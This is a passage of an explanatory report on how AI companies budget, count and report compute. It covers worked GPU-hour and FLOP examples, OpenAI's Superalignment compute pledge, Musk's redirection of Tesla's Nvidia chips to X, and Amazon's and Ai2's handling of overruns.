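# Compute budgets in AI development: overruns, diversions and honest reporting under deadlines

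## How compute is budgeted, spent and counted

Compute is the computing work that goes into developing and running AI models. Companies measure it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time, or money. The work runs on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which Nvidia designs. Google largely uses its own tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a large model ties up thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and even the richest companies have fewer than their staff ask for, so managers ration them. Each team or project receives an allocation, which is an amount of compute for a stated period, and plans its work around it.

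When plans slip, a team may use more compute than it was allocated (an overrun), use its allocation for something other than the stated purpose (a diversion), or publish a figure that omits part of the work. Whether any of this is dishonest depends on details that outsiders rarely see, such as who agreed to what and what the published figure counts.

### Who needs the chips

Developers first pre-train a language model by having it learn to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, they use human feedback, specialised data and trial-and-error practice on tasks to turn the raw model into something people can use. Researchers also run experiments for both stages, mostly on smaller models, and many of the experiments fail. Safety researchers need chips to test models for dangerous behaviour and to study ways of controlling them. After a product is released, the developer also needs chips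 at all hours for inference, which means running the model to answer customers.

These uses are hard to separate. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said at an event that the company's models are now in more or less constant training and that he wanted people to stop talking about training versus inference. If that is right, a company has real discretion over how it classifies a given chip-hour.

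Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that he spends an hour a week on the allocation of AI chips and has figures for the compute each project and team is using. He also said that anything Google commits to a cloud customer is "sacrosanct" because the commitment is a contract. Google's own researchers have no such contract. Current and former employees told Bloomberg, for *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), that research, search and cloud compete for the same TPUs, and that projects tied to Gemini, Google's main model, get priority. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for sending compute to the most important priorities.

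OpenAI sets compute budgets at quarterly meetings. Between meetings, researchers can ask for "flex" compute beyond the budget, Fortune (2024) reported. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) described researchers applying to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their idea. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term, foundational research takes the majority of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true, because Chen might classify much language-model work as foundational while someone on the video team might classify it as product work. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would settle the question.

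Nvidia's own researchers can't get as many GPUs as they want. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the company, told Goldman (2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*) that his teams' main complaint is wanting more GPUs, and that the chief executive sometimes answers that those chips are already sold.

If a training run falls behind and the release date cannot move, the obvious remedy is more chips, which in the short term have to come from other projects. Andrew Dai, who left Google to found a start-up, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Another former Google researcher, Ioannis Antonoglou, thought that post-training got too little compute during the push to build Gemini. Dai also said that researchers who want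 more chips now favour short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. These sources mostly run companies that compete with Google for staff and investors, so their complaints should be treated with some caution, but the claim about the 2024 pause is specific and therefore harder to attribute to general grievance.

### From chips to operations

The basic unit of the work itself is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a speed; FLOP alone is an amount.) Four quantities give the total for a training run:

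$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give this as one of two standard ways to estimate training compute. "Chips" is the number working on the run at once, and "seconds" is how long they work. Peak FLOP per second is the top speed in the manufacturer's specification. It depends on the chip and the number format, since chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful model calculations. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the typical value for large distributed runs at around 30 to 50% in its documentation page *Estimation*.

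Breakdowns can cut the useful work further. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, cites a Meta training run on 16,384 GPUs that had 419 component failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers limit the damage by saving the model's state at regular intervals (a checkpoint), but saving takes time, and a crash still loses any work done since the last checkpoint. Two utilisation figures are comparable only if they treat these stoppages the same way.

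The word "utilisation" can mislead because it has several meanings. Many monitoring tools show a "GPU utilization" percentage, which is the fraction of time in which at least one program is running on the chip, according to the documentation of the cloud company CoreWeave. A GPU can show 100% on that measure while doing very little arithmetic. Cluster managers also use the word for the share of their GPUs that have a job. Here it always means the share of peak speed.

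The result of Sevilla and colleagues' other method doesn't depend on which chips are used or how well they perform. The method multiplies the number of connections in the model by two operations each, then by three to cover learning as well as prediction, then by the number of training examples and the number of passes through them. For a standard language model, this comes to about six operations per connection per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 300 billion connections that reads 11.4 trillion tokens once therefore needs about 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some software tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip specifications usually count it as two. A careless comparison can therefore be off by a factor of two.

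A GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it does anything useful, and multiplying GPU-hours by a price gives a cost in dollars. The price is the part most open to argument. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of pricing the same kind of run. One multiplies chip-hours by the rental price that cloud companies advertise. The other starts from the purchase price of the chips and counts only the value they lose during the run, plus electricity. The rental method gave figures about twice as high on average. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the paper estimated 40 million dollars by the loss-of-value method and 800 million to buy the hardware outright, so two honest figures for the cost of one model can differ twentyfold.

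### A run that falls behind schedule

Suppose a team plans a final training run, the one that will produce the released model, on 10,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, Nvidia's figure for its H100 in a 16-bit number format, and the team expects 40% utilisation. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the formula gives about 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The allocation is 10,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours, or 14.4 million GPU-hours, which costs 28.8 million dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour.

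Then utilisation turns out to be 30%. To train the same model on the same data, the team must run for longer or find more chips.

| | Plan | Same chips, later finish | Same date, more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 13,333 |
| Days | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Total FLOP | 2.05 × 10²⁵ | 2.05 × 10²⁵ | 2.05 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours | 14.4 million | 19.2 million | 19.2 million |
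| Cost at $2 an hour | $28.8 million | $38.4 million | $38.4 million |

Either way, the run takes a third more GPU-hours and costs a third more, but the FLOP total stays the same. A manager who receives only the FLOP figure will think the run went to plan. If the engineers calculated that figure by counting the model's operations, they didn't use the number of chips or days in the calculation.

The case with more chips assumes that the team knows about the problem on day one. If it finds out on day 30, it has done only three-eighths of the work and needs about 16,667 chips for the remaining 30 days to keep the date. The total is still 19.2 million GPU-hours, but the team must now ask the rest of the company for 6,667 extra chips instead of 3,333. In practice it would need somewhat more, since utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows. The team now has the most reason to take chips without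 asking, or to be vague about how the run is going.

### Five things that look alike

The team in the example is allocated 14.4 million GPU-hours and uses 19.2 million. The table doesn't include the facts needed to interpret the difference.

If the team's leader takes the utilisation figures to the person who holds the budget, and that person assigns the extra chips, the overrun is approved. It may reflect poor planning or bad luck with hardware, but everyone who needed to know about it did. OpenAI's flex requests are a formal channel for such approvals, and older arrangements were looser. At Google Brain, the research lab that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, researchers held credits for an internal market in chips, and some used their teammates' credits while the teammates were asleep or on holiday, a former member told Bloomberg. A crude log would show one person far over the limit,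 even though the colleagues had pooled their credits on purpose.

An unapproved overrun is the same 4.8 million extra hours without anyone's agreement. The team leaves its jobs running on chips past the end of its booking, though it may still report every hour truthfully afterwards. Overruns are harder to identify because most large clusters now lend out idle chips automatically. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes the system at Runway, which makes video-generation models. Each team there has a reserved quota, and a shared pool borrows whatever the teams leave idle. In the paper's example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs and are using 64, 24 and none, so the pool can borrow 64. When a team wants its chips back, the system stops the jobs running on them, though the handover can take 20 to 30 minutes. The pool can therefore use far more than its own small quota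 without breaking any rule. Real discrepancies also occur. Some programs use GPUs in ways that the quota system doesn't track, and when managers cut a team's quota, jobs that are already running generally continue, so the cut itself can put the team over its limit.

A diversion uses compute for a purpose other than the one it was assigned to. Suppose the company had assigned 4.8 million GPU-hours to safety testing and the team used them to finish pre-training. The company's total would still be correct, and only a record of each job's purpose would show the diversion. It also matters who made the change. When Google's managers paused research projects in 2024 to free compute for a large run, they had the authority to change the allocation. That may break a promise to the researchers, but it differs from a team quietly moving its own hours.

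A company can also report an accurate figure with a narrow scope. "The final training run used 19.2 million GPU-hours" is true but leaves out the experiments, failed attempts and post-training. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total compute behind a model is between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, which here would mean 23 to 77 million GPU-hours. They based that range on models from 2023 and earlier, and the ratio may be quite different now. The 19.2 million figure is honest if the company labels it as the final run only, but presenting it as the compute needed to develop the model is misreporting.

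In the worked example, the team could falsely write that the run used 14.4 million GPU-hours. If asked whether the run stayed within budget, it could also mislead the manager by truthfully replying that the run used 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as planned. A FLOP figure alone is therefore a poor answer to a question about spending. FLOP does suit other purposes, such as legal thresholds that use training compute as a rough proxy for a model's capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* discusses this use on behalf of the industry.

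### What the public record holds

No public case appears to show a team at a leading AI company falsifying its internal compute records. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because the logs are private and a company that caught a team doing it would have little reason to disclose it.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. Social media posts alleged that the intern had injected code into a GPU cluster used for AI training and caused up to 10 million dollars in damage; the company disputed parts of the story, Fortune (2024) reported in October. The alleged sabotage would have wasted compute, but nobody seems to have claimed that the intern misstated how much the company had used.

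Amazon ranked employees by how much they used AI tools at work, and some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking, one of them after managers had complained of too little AI use. Amazon said it closed the leaderboard because it had served its purpose. The ranking measured the use of AI tools, not model development, but the same thing could easily happen there if managers tracked a number and staff felt pressure to meet it.

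The University of Florida's computing service terminates jobs whose GPUs sit at 0% utilisation for an hour. UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* reports that some users responded by running fake workloads to keep their GPUs. This works because the check only detects whether anything is running. The policy now threatens a two-week suspension for a first offence and a permanent ban for users from outside the university who do it again.

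Measurements taken from the chip are harder to falsify. Ahn, Migdal and colleagues (2026), at Nvidia, estimate utilisation from two hardware counters, one for how busy the chip's matrix-arithmetic units are and one for its clock speed, so they don't rely on the job to report its own performance. Across 608 production training jobs, their estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the figures the jobs reported. That is probably good enough to flag a badly wrong claim, but too loose to prove that someone misreported by a few percentage points. The counters also don't show what the arithmetic is for, so a fake job that multiplies large matrices all day would look busy, and a diverted job would look like any other.

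Evidence about the leading companies has to come from other sources. Insiders talk to journalists, often anonymously and often after losing an argument over chips. Executives make general statements, like Chen's about foundational research, that nobody outside can check. Engineers publish papers and posts on how their systems work, and companies that sell shares must file documents for investors, with legal penalties for false ones. Outsiders can also put published details into the compute formula, but this reveals only large discrepancies. Someone who knew the chip type and the FLOP total in the worked example, and assumed utilisation between 30 and 50%, would infer that the run took between 11.5 and 19.2 million GPU-hours, a range that includes both the original plan and the overrun.

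## Compute promised for one purpose and used for another: OpenAI's safety pledge and Tesla's chips

Outsiders can sometimes learn how a company used its compute from insiders or leaked emails, without having to estimate it from chip counts. Both kinds of disclosure happened in the spring of 2024. In May, people close to a safety team at OpenAI told a reporter that the company had never given the team the compute it had publicly promised. Two weeks later CNBC reported, based on leaked Nvidia emails, that Elon Musk had sent Nvidia chips reserved for Tesla, the carmaker he runs, to his private companies X and xAI.

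The two cases differ under the report's definitions. OpenAI made a vague promise and, by most accounts, never turned it into an allocation. Musk diverted compute in a fairly plain sense, and the dispute is over whether Tesla lost anything as a result. Nobody has shown that either company published a false compute figure.

### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), were to lead the team. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period.

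The words "to date" fix the amount as of July 2023, so the pledge would not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. Many retellings left out this limit. The South China Morning Post ran a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, and Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Someone who saw only the short version could reasonably have expected a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI owned in 2025 or 2026.

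"Secured" is also imprecise. It might mean only chips that were already running, or it might include chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. Those amounts could be very different for a company that is buying quickly.

OpenAI also pledged the compute to a problem rather than to a team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, through "to deployment", so it could count other teams' work towards the 20%. But the same announcement describes the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, so routine safety training for those models presumably shouldn't count. The line would be hard to draw in practice, since a method for supervising the next model may also be a step towards supervising a much smarter one.

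### Twenty units over four years

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and the whole company also used 100 units in the first year of the pledge. The pledge would then be 20 units. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate its share. It could have been 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

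Suppose also that OpenAI's total compute triples every year. I chose this figure to keep the arithmetic easy, and it is not an estimate. The percentages below are shares of the company's total compute for the same period.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 5 units a year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
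| Most in year four | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 units a year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| A fifth of everything | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

On the even schedule, the safety work gets one in every 20 units the company uses at the start and one in every 540 at the end, and OpenAI would still have kept its pledge exactly. A reader of the headlines would have expected the safety work to get 800 units over the four years, forty times the 20 it would have received.

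Twenty units a year is a plausible reading of the pledge. If "compute" means chips, and OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years, those chips supply 20 units every year. If "compute" means a stock of chip-hours to be used up, the total over the four years is 20. Anyone drafting a budget line would have had to choose between these readings almost immediately, but the team never heard which one applied, which suggests that nobody drafted one.

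There is a reasonable argument for leaving most of the compute to the end. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and only then to use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. A team following that plan needs most of its chips late. Chips are also easier to spare late, because 17 units out of 2,700 is a smaller share than 5 out of 100. But nobody can show that such a pledge has been broken until the final year is nearly over. OpenAI's four years end in July 2027, so as of October 2026 the company could still, in principle, deliver everything it promised.

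### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team got far less, through the same quarterly budget as everyone else. The leadership routinely refused its requests for extra "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

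A four-year promise is hard to keep through quarterly budgets, because every three months the safety team has to compete again with projects that have release dates. A manager can cut the team's share each time while sincerely intending to make it up later. The refusals weaken the argument for a late schedule, though, because if the team was asking for more chips in its first year, it evidently had uses for them. It published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

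The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Five people supported his account and said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, which left the team without the one person with enough standing to argue for its chips. Another source disputed this account and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

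Both versions could be true, since a shortage can begin in July and get worse in November. But when it began affects how to judge the pledge. If the team had enough compute until November, a boardroom fight may have derailed a sincere commitment. If it was short from the first quarter, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the commitment.

These sources had the usual weaknesses of anonymous insiders, but they took a real risk by talking. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company, though Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork. The sources all agreed on the central point, that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023, and OpenAI did not deny it when given the chance.

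That is good evidence against 20 units a year, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was behind on an even schedule of 5 units a year. At that rate, the team would have received roughly 4 units out of 100 in the ten months or so it existed, which is also far below 20%. Kahn's headline claim that OpenAI "never delivered" is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The company hadn't delivered the compute, but on the most literal reading of the pledge, most of it wasn't due yet.

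In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word New Yorker article on Altman, which they discussed on a podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives a more exact figure for the team's share, 1 to 2% of compute, but doesn't specify which compute. If it means the July 2023 amount, the team was well short of even 5 units a year. If it means what OpenAI was running in the spring of 2024, the team could have been on schedule. At a tripling each year, the company's compute would have grown about two and a half times in ten months, so 2% of the larger total would equal 5% of the July 2023 amount. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI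 broke its promise.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a non-profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The lawyers therefore probably had little opportunity to examine one research team's budget and bring out better records.

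### A promise that never became an allocation

Under the definitions used here, compute is diverted only if it was first allocated to something else. If Kahn's sources are right, the Superalignment team never had an allocation of the promised size, so giving the chips it wanted to other projects was not a diversion. Those projects presumably did have allocations, and an internal audit would have found every team more or less within its budget.

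OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its compute to safety, but it seems that nobody turned the pledge into a budget line. One could object that the pledge itself assigned the compute, so whoever used the missing share diverted it. This objection has some merit, because the July 2023 announcement was also a job advertisement. It asked machine-learning researchers to apply, including those who had never worked on alignment, and the promised compute was presumably part of the attraction for those choosing between employers. Even so, calling both a promise to recruits and a budget line allocations would hide the apparent failure to budget the compute.

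It is harder to say whether OpenAI misreported anything, because a pledge concerns the future. The pledge would have been misleading in July 2023 if the company had no plan to keep it, or if its leaders knew that people would take it to mean far more than they intended. No public document establishes either. The vague wording fits both a company keeping its options open and busy people writing a blog post. If OpenAI had later claimed to be meeting the pledge while the team was getting 1%, that would clearly have been misreporting.

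Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed "to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. The passages that Kahn quotes contain no compute figure. They suggest that the leadership had changed its mind about what kind of safety research to fund, which it was entitled to do. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. An obvious addition would have been how much of the 20% it had spent and who would get the rest. Outsiders can't work that out unless OpenAI discloses its compute use by purpose.

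### Twelve thousand H100s

Tesla trains its self-driving software on H100s, the Nvidia chips in the earlier worked example. In December 2023 someone at Nvidia wrote in an internal memo that Musk was putting a cluster at X, the social network formerly called Twitter, ahead of Tesla's by redirecting 12,000 H100s "originally slated for Tesla to X instead". CNBC reported the memo on 4 June 2024, and Musk confirmed the transfer the same day, as Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024) reports. Musk also founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and has since merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX.

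In exchange for the transferred chips, Tesla was to receive 12,000 H100s that X had on order for January and June, according to the memo's text in Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*. CNBC calculated that the swap would delay Tesla's delivery of more than $500 million worth of processors by months.

The quoted parts of the memo don't include the split of the 12,000 chips between January and June. If half reached Tesla one month late and half six months late, the delay would total 42,000 chip-months, or about 31 million GPU-hours. That is more than twice the 14.4 million allocated to the whole training run in the worked example.

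The estimate of 31 million GPU-hours assumes that Tesla could have plugged the chips in. Musk wrote that it couldn't, and that they "would have just sat in a warehouse". He added that an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would hold 50,000 H100s for training the self-driving software. Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk told Nvidia to ship thousands of GPUs reserved for Tesla* has the fuller text of the post. If Musk is right, the true loss was much smaller and may have been zero.

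His explanation is plausible, because many companies have found it easier to order chips than to find buildings and power for them. But it is odd that the swap assigned X's January delivery to Tesla if Tesla had no room for chips in December and its new building was still only "almost complete" the following June. Perhaps Tesla expected the building to be ready sooner, or had a little space elsewhere. Construction and power records would show whether it did, but they are not public.

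### What Tesla's investors had heard

On 23 April 2024, about four months after the memo, Musk told investors on an earnings call that Tesla had roughly 35,000 H100s active and expected to have around 85,000 by the end of the year. Five days later he wrote on X that Tesla would spend around 10 billion dollars on AI in 2024. In an email from late April that CNBC also saw, Nvidia staff wrote that his statements conflicted with Tesla's bookings.

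Musk replied in June that Nvidia could see only part of the spending, since about half was internal. His best guess for Tesla's purchases from Nvidia that year was $3 billion to $4 billion. His figures are at least consistent with each other. The 35,000 chips already running and the 50,000 planned for Texas add up to 85,000. CNBC's numbers imply a price of about $42,000 a chip or slightly more, so another 50,000 would cost somewhat over $2 billion, which his estimate would cover.

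None of this shows that Tesla had placed the orders by April, and the Nvidia staff seem to have thought it hadn't. But a December target can honestly exceed April's orders if the buyer plans to order more. Judging whether Musk misled investors would require knowing how far the target exceeded the orders and what Tesla planned to buy at the time, and CNBC's report, as other outlets relayed it, includes neither.

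In a letter to Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) argued that the warehouse explanation contradicted what Musk had told investors. She concluded that he had put a private company ahead of Tesla, exaggerated Tesla's AI plans, or both. She relied partly on the target of 85,000 chips. That part of her argument is weak, since a company can lack space one winter and sensibly plan to have it by the next.

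Her other piece of evidence is better. On an earnings call in 2023, Musk had said that Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia would deliver it. If Tesla couldn't house chips that were ready to ship in December, this was no longer true, and investors who had relied on it would have wanted to know. They seem to have found out from CNBC, about six months after the memo. On the morning of CNBC's report, Tesla's shares gave up their gains and fell by as much as 1.3%. Warren doesn't consider that the building may simply have been late. That would be bad planning, and Tesla would still have had a reason to tell investors.

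So there may be an omission here, but no figure has been proven false. The diversion is much clearer, because Nvidia had assigned the chips to Tesla's order and Musk sent them to another company for its own use. The warehouse argument affects only how much harm this did.

Runway's teams routinely lend out idle chips, but they follow rules set in advance, and one company owns all the chips. Tesla and X had different shareholders, and Musk was on both sides of the deal. He held about 13% of Tesla at the time and had threatened in January 2024 to develop AI outside the company unless he got around 25% of the votes. The swap might still have been fair to both companies if X's later delivery was worth as much to Tesla, or if X paid to get its chips first, though Bloomberg mentions no payment.

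### Who could check

At both OpenAI and Tesla, top leaders decided how to allocate the compute. A usage log compares what a team used with what it was allocated, so it would not have revealed either decision. It would have shown the Superalignment team staying within its modest budget. It would not have shown the 12,000 chips at Tesla at all, because they went to X before Tesla could switch them on. Musk demanded in 2026 that engineers justify their GPU use, but such a rule applies to the people below him, not to his own decisions.

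The people affected had different remedies. OpenAI's researchers could cite a blog post, complain or leave. Tesla's shareholders had a legal claim, because directors and executives owe a company a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put its interests ahead of their own.

On 13 June 2024, nine days after CNBC's report, a pension fund for bakers and Teamsters in Cleveland and two individual shareholders sued in Delaware, where Tesla was then incorporated. Theirs was a derivative suit, brought on Tesla's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. They alleged that Musk had breached his duty by founding xAI, hiring Tesla's employees for it, using Tesla's data, and diverting chips from Tesla to X and xAI, and that the directors had failed to supervise him. Shareholders had brought two other suits against Musk and the board in the preceding weeks. To judge by the summaries in the Delaware Court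 of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), those focused on insider trading and on xAI's founding and hiring, and only the Cleveland suit was about the chips.

A few hours after the Cleveland group filed, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's legal home to Texas. The move came with a new bylaw that requires derivative suits to be filed in Texas courts. Nearly two years later, on 13 April 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three Delaware cases because of that bylaw. The shareholders had argued that Tesla won the vote with misleading statements, but she held that the bylaw still applied to them because they hadn't argued that anyone misled voters about the bylaw itself, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”* (2026) explains. She did not decide whether Musk had wronged Tesla by moving the chips.

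Where the cases are heard could matter a good deal, because Texas has made corporate cases far harder to bring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026), which covered the shareholders' appeal in May. In September they were still asking Delaware's Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*). The court appears not to have ruled by early October 2026. If a judge in either state lets the chip claim go ahead, the shareholders could test Musk's explanation by asking for records showing when the Texas building had power, when each batch of chips arrived, and whether Tesla's directors knew about the swap before Nvidia's staff wrote it down.

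## Detecting and preventing overruns: Amazon, SpaceX and Ai2

Several teams at Amazon overspent on AI, apparently by mistake, and in the worst case nobody noticed for five months. By contrast, the leaders of OpenAI and Tesla knew where their companies' chips were going. The Financial Times reported the Amazon cases in July 2026 after reviewing internal discussions, and Jacobs summarises them in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*.

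The project in the title used Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, to match information about authors with product listings. It cost $1.8 million, which was 860% over budget, and it didn't work. Those two figures imply the original budget, in dollars:

$$\text{budget} = \frac{1{,}800{,}000}{1 + 8.6} = 187{,}500$$

The overrun was therefore about $1.61 million. If the team spent the $1.8 million evenly over the five months, it was spending about $12,000 a day and passed its budget on day 16. A faulty program rarely spends so evenly, so the real date could have been much later, but the team would probably have caught the problem well before the bill reached $1.8 million if it had checked weekly.

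A financial auditing tool ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs. A project to speed up deliveries cost $134,000 more than planned, and Amazon took more than two weeks to notice. Jacobs doesn't give either project's budget, so these may have been small overruns on large projects.

Amazon objected to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples" and presenting them as business as usual. The objection is partly fair. The cases came up internally because they had gone wrong, nobody has published the number of projects that stayed within budget, and the sums are tiny for a company with more than $180 billion in quarterly revenue. But a senior employee told the Financial Times that it was difficult to work out how much anything involving AI cost, which suggests that the problem went beyond a few teams. Amazon had also been encouraging its staff to use AI heavily, so a large bill may have looked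 like a good sign until costs began to rise and the company stepped back.

All three projects used AI models rather than training them, so they reveal little about how Amazon develops its own. They do show how late an overrun can be discovered, even at a company that sells metered computing.

### Why usage bills are hard to track

When a team trains a model on its own chips, the number of chips limits its spending. Ten thousand chips supply at most 240,000 GPU-hours a day, and a team that wants more has to get chips from someone else, who will probably notice. A team that calls a model over the internet has no such limit, because the provider charges for every token the model reads or writes and will supply as many as the program requests.

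Using AI to check a million listings at one cent each would cost $10,000. If a small fault made the program check every listing ten times, the bill would be $100,000, but the list of matches would be the same, so an engineer who looked only at the output would see nothing wrong. In conventional software, the same fault might waste a few hours on a cheap server. In an internal meeting, senior engineers at Amazon called such AI errors "catastrophically expensive" and their conventional equivalents "trivially cheap".

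Agents make forecasting even harder. An agent is a program in which the model's output determines the next step, so a task may take five calls to the model or five hundred. Nobody knows the cost until the agent has finished, and the team may not learn it until someone adds up the charges.

### Alerts, soft quotas and hard stops

An alert is a message that spending has reached some level, for example 80% of the budget. It doesn't stop the work, so it is useful only if someone with the authority to act reads it. For Amazon's author-matching project, an 80% alert would have gone out at $150,000, or on day 13 if spending was steady.

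A soft quota lets a team exceed its allocation, but on worse terms. In Run:ai, Nvidia's software for sharing GPUs, a job that the scheduler may not interrupt must fit within the project's quota, according to Nvidia's *Workload priority control*. A job that may be interrupted, or preempted, can also use spare chips beyond the quota, but it can lose them at any time to higher-priority work.

A hard stop refuses further work at the limit, so much depends on how the operator defines that limit. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) runs Berzelius, a machine for AI research. According to NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits*, a project can't have more than its monthly allocation of GPU-hours scheduled at once. Any new job beyond that has to wait, but the system never stops a running job to make way for a more important one. Because the cap covers only what is scheduled at one time, a project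 could apparently finish one batch of jobs, start another, and exceed its allocation for the month. Its heavy recent use would lower its priority, so on a busy machine it would probably wait longer each time.

A hard stop at $187,500 would have saved Amazon about $1.61 million with very little disruption, since matching authors to listings can usually wait a day or two while someone checks the bill. Even a stop at twice the budget would have saved over $1.4 million. The same rule would be dangerous for a service that answers customers, or for a large training run in its last week, when a stop could leave thousands of chips idle and delay a release. For such work, a soft quota or an alert to a named person makes more sense, though it leaves some risk of overspending. Amazon's engineers are now building automated limits on AI use and better real-time tracking of spending, according to people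 who spoke to the Financial Times.

### How Ai2's researchers got around the old rules

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has published an unusually frank account of how it shares chips among its staff. About 150 researchers use thousands of Nvidia GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024. At any moment, they are requesting two to three times more GPUs than are available.

Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026) describes four measures that build on each other. Availability is how often the hardware is healthy and ready. Occupancy is the share of available time that the scheduler has assigned to a job. Impact is how often the most valuable jobs get the chips, and utilisation is the share of a chip's capacity that a job uses while it runs. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs, with availability of 95%, occupancy of 98% and utilisation of 40%. Then 950 GPUs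 are available, 931 have a job, and together they do as much as about 372 GPUs would at full speed. This calculation leaves out impact, which depends on which jobs the scheduler picked.

Ai2's old scheduler ranked jobs by priority. Researchers could also protect jobs from preemption, up to a per-team limit on the number of GPUs protected at once. They gave up nothing by using high priority or protection, so they used both freely, and eventually only jobs marked HIGH got any GPU time.

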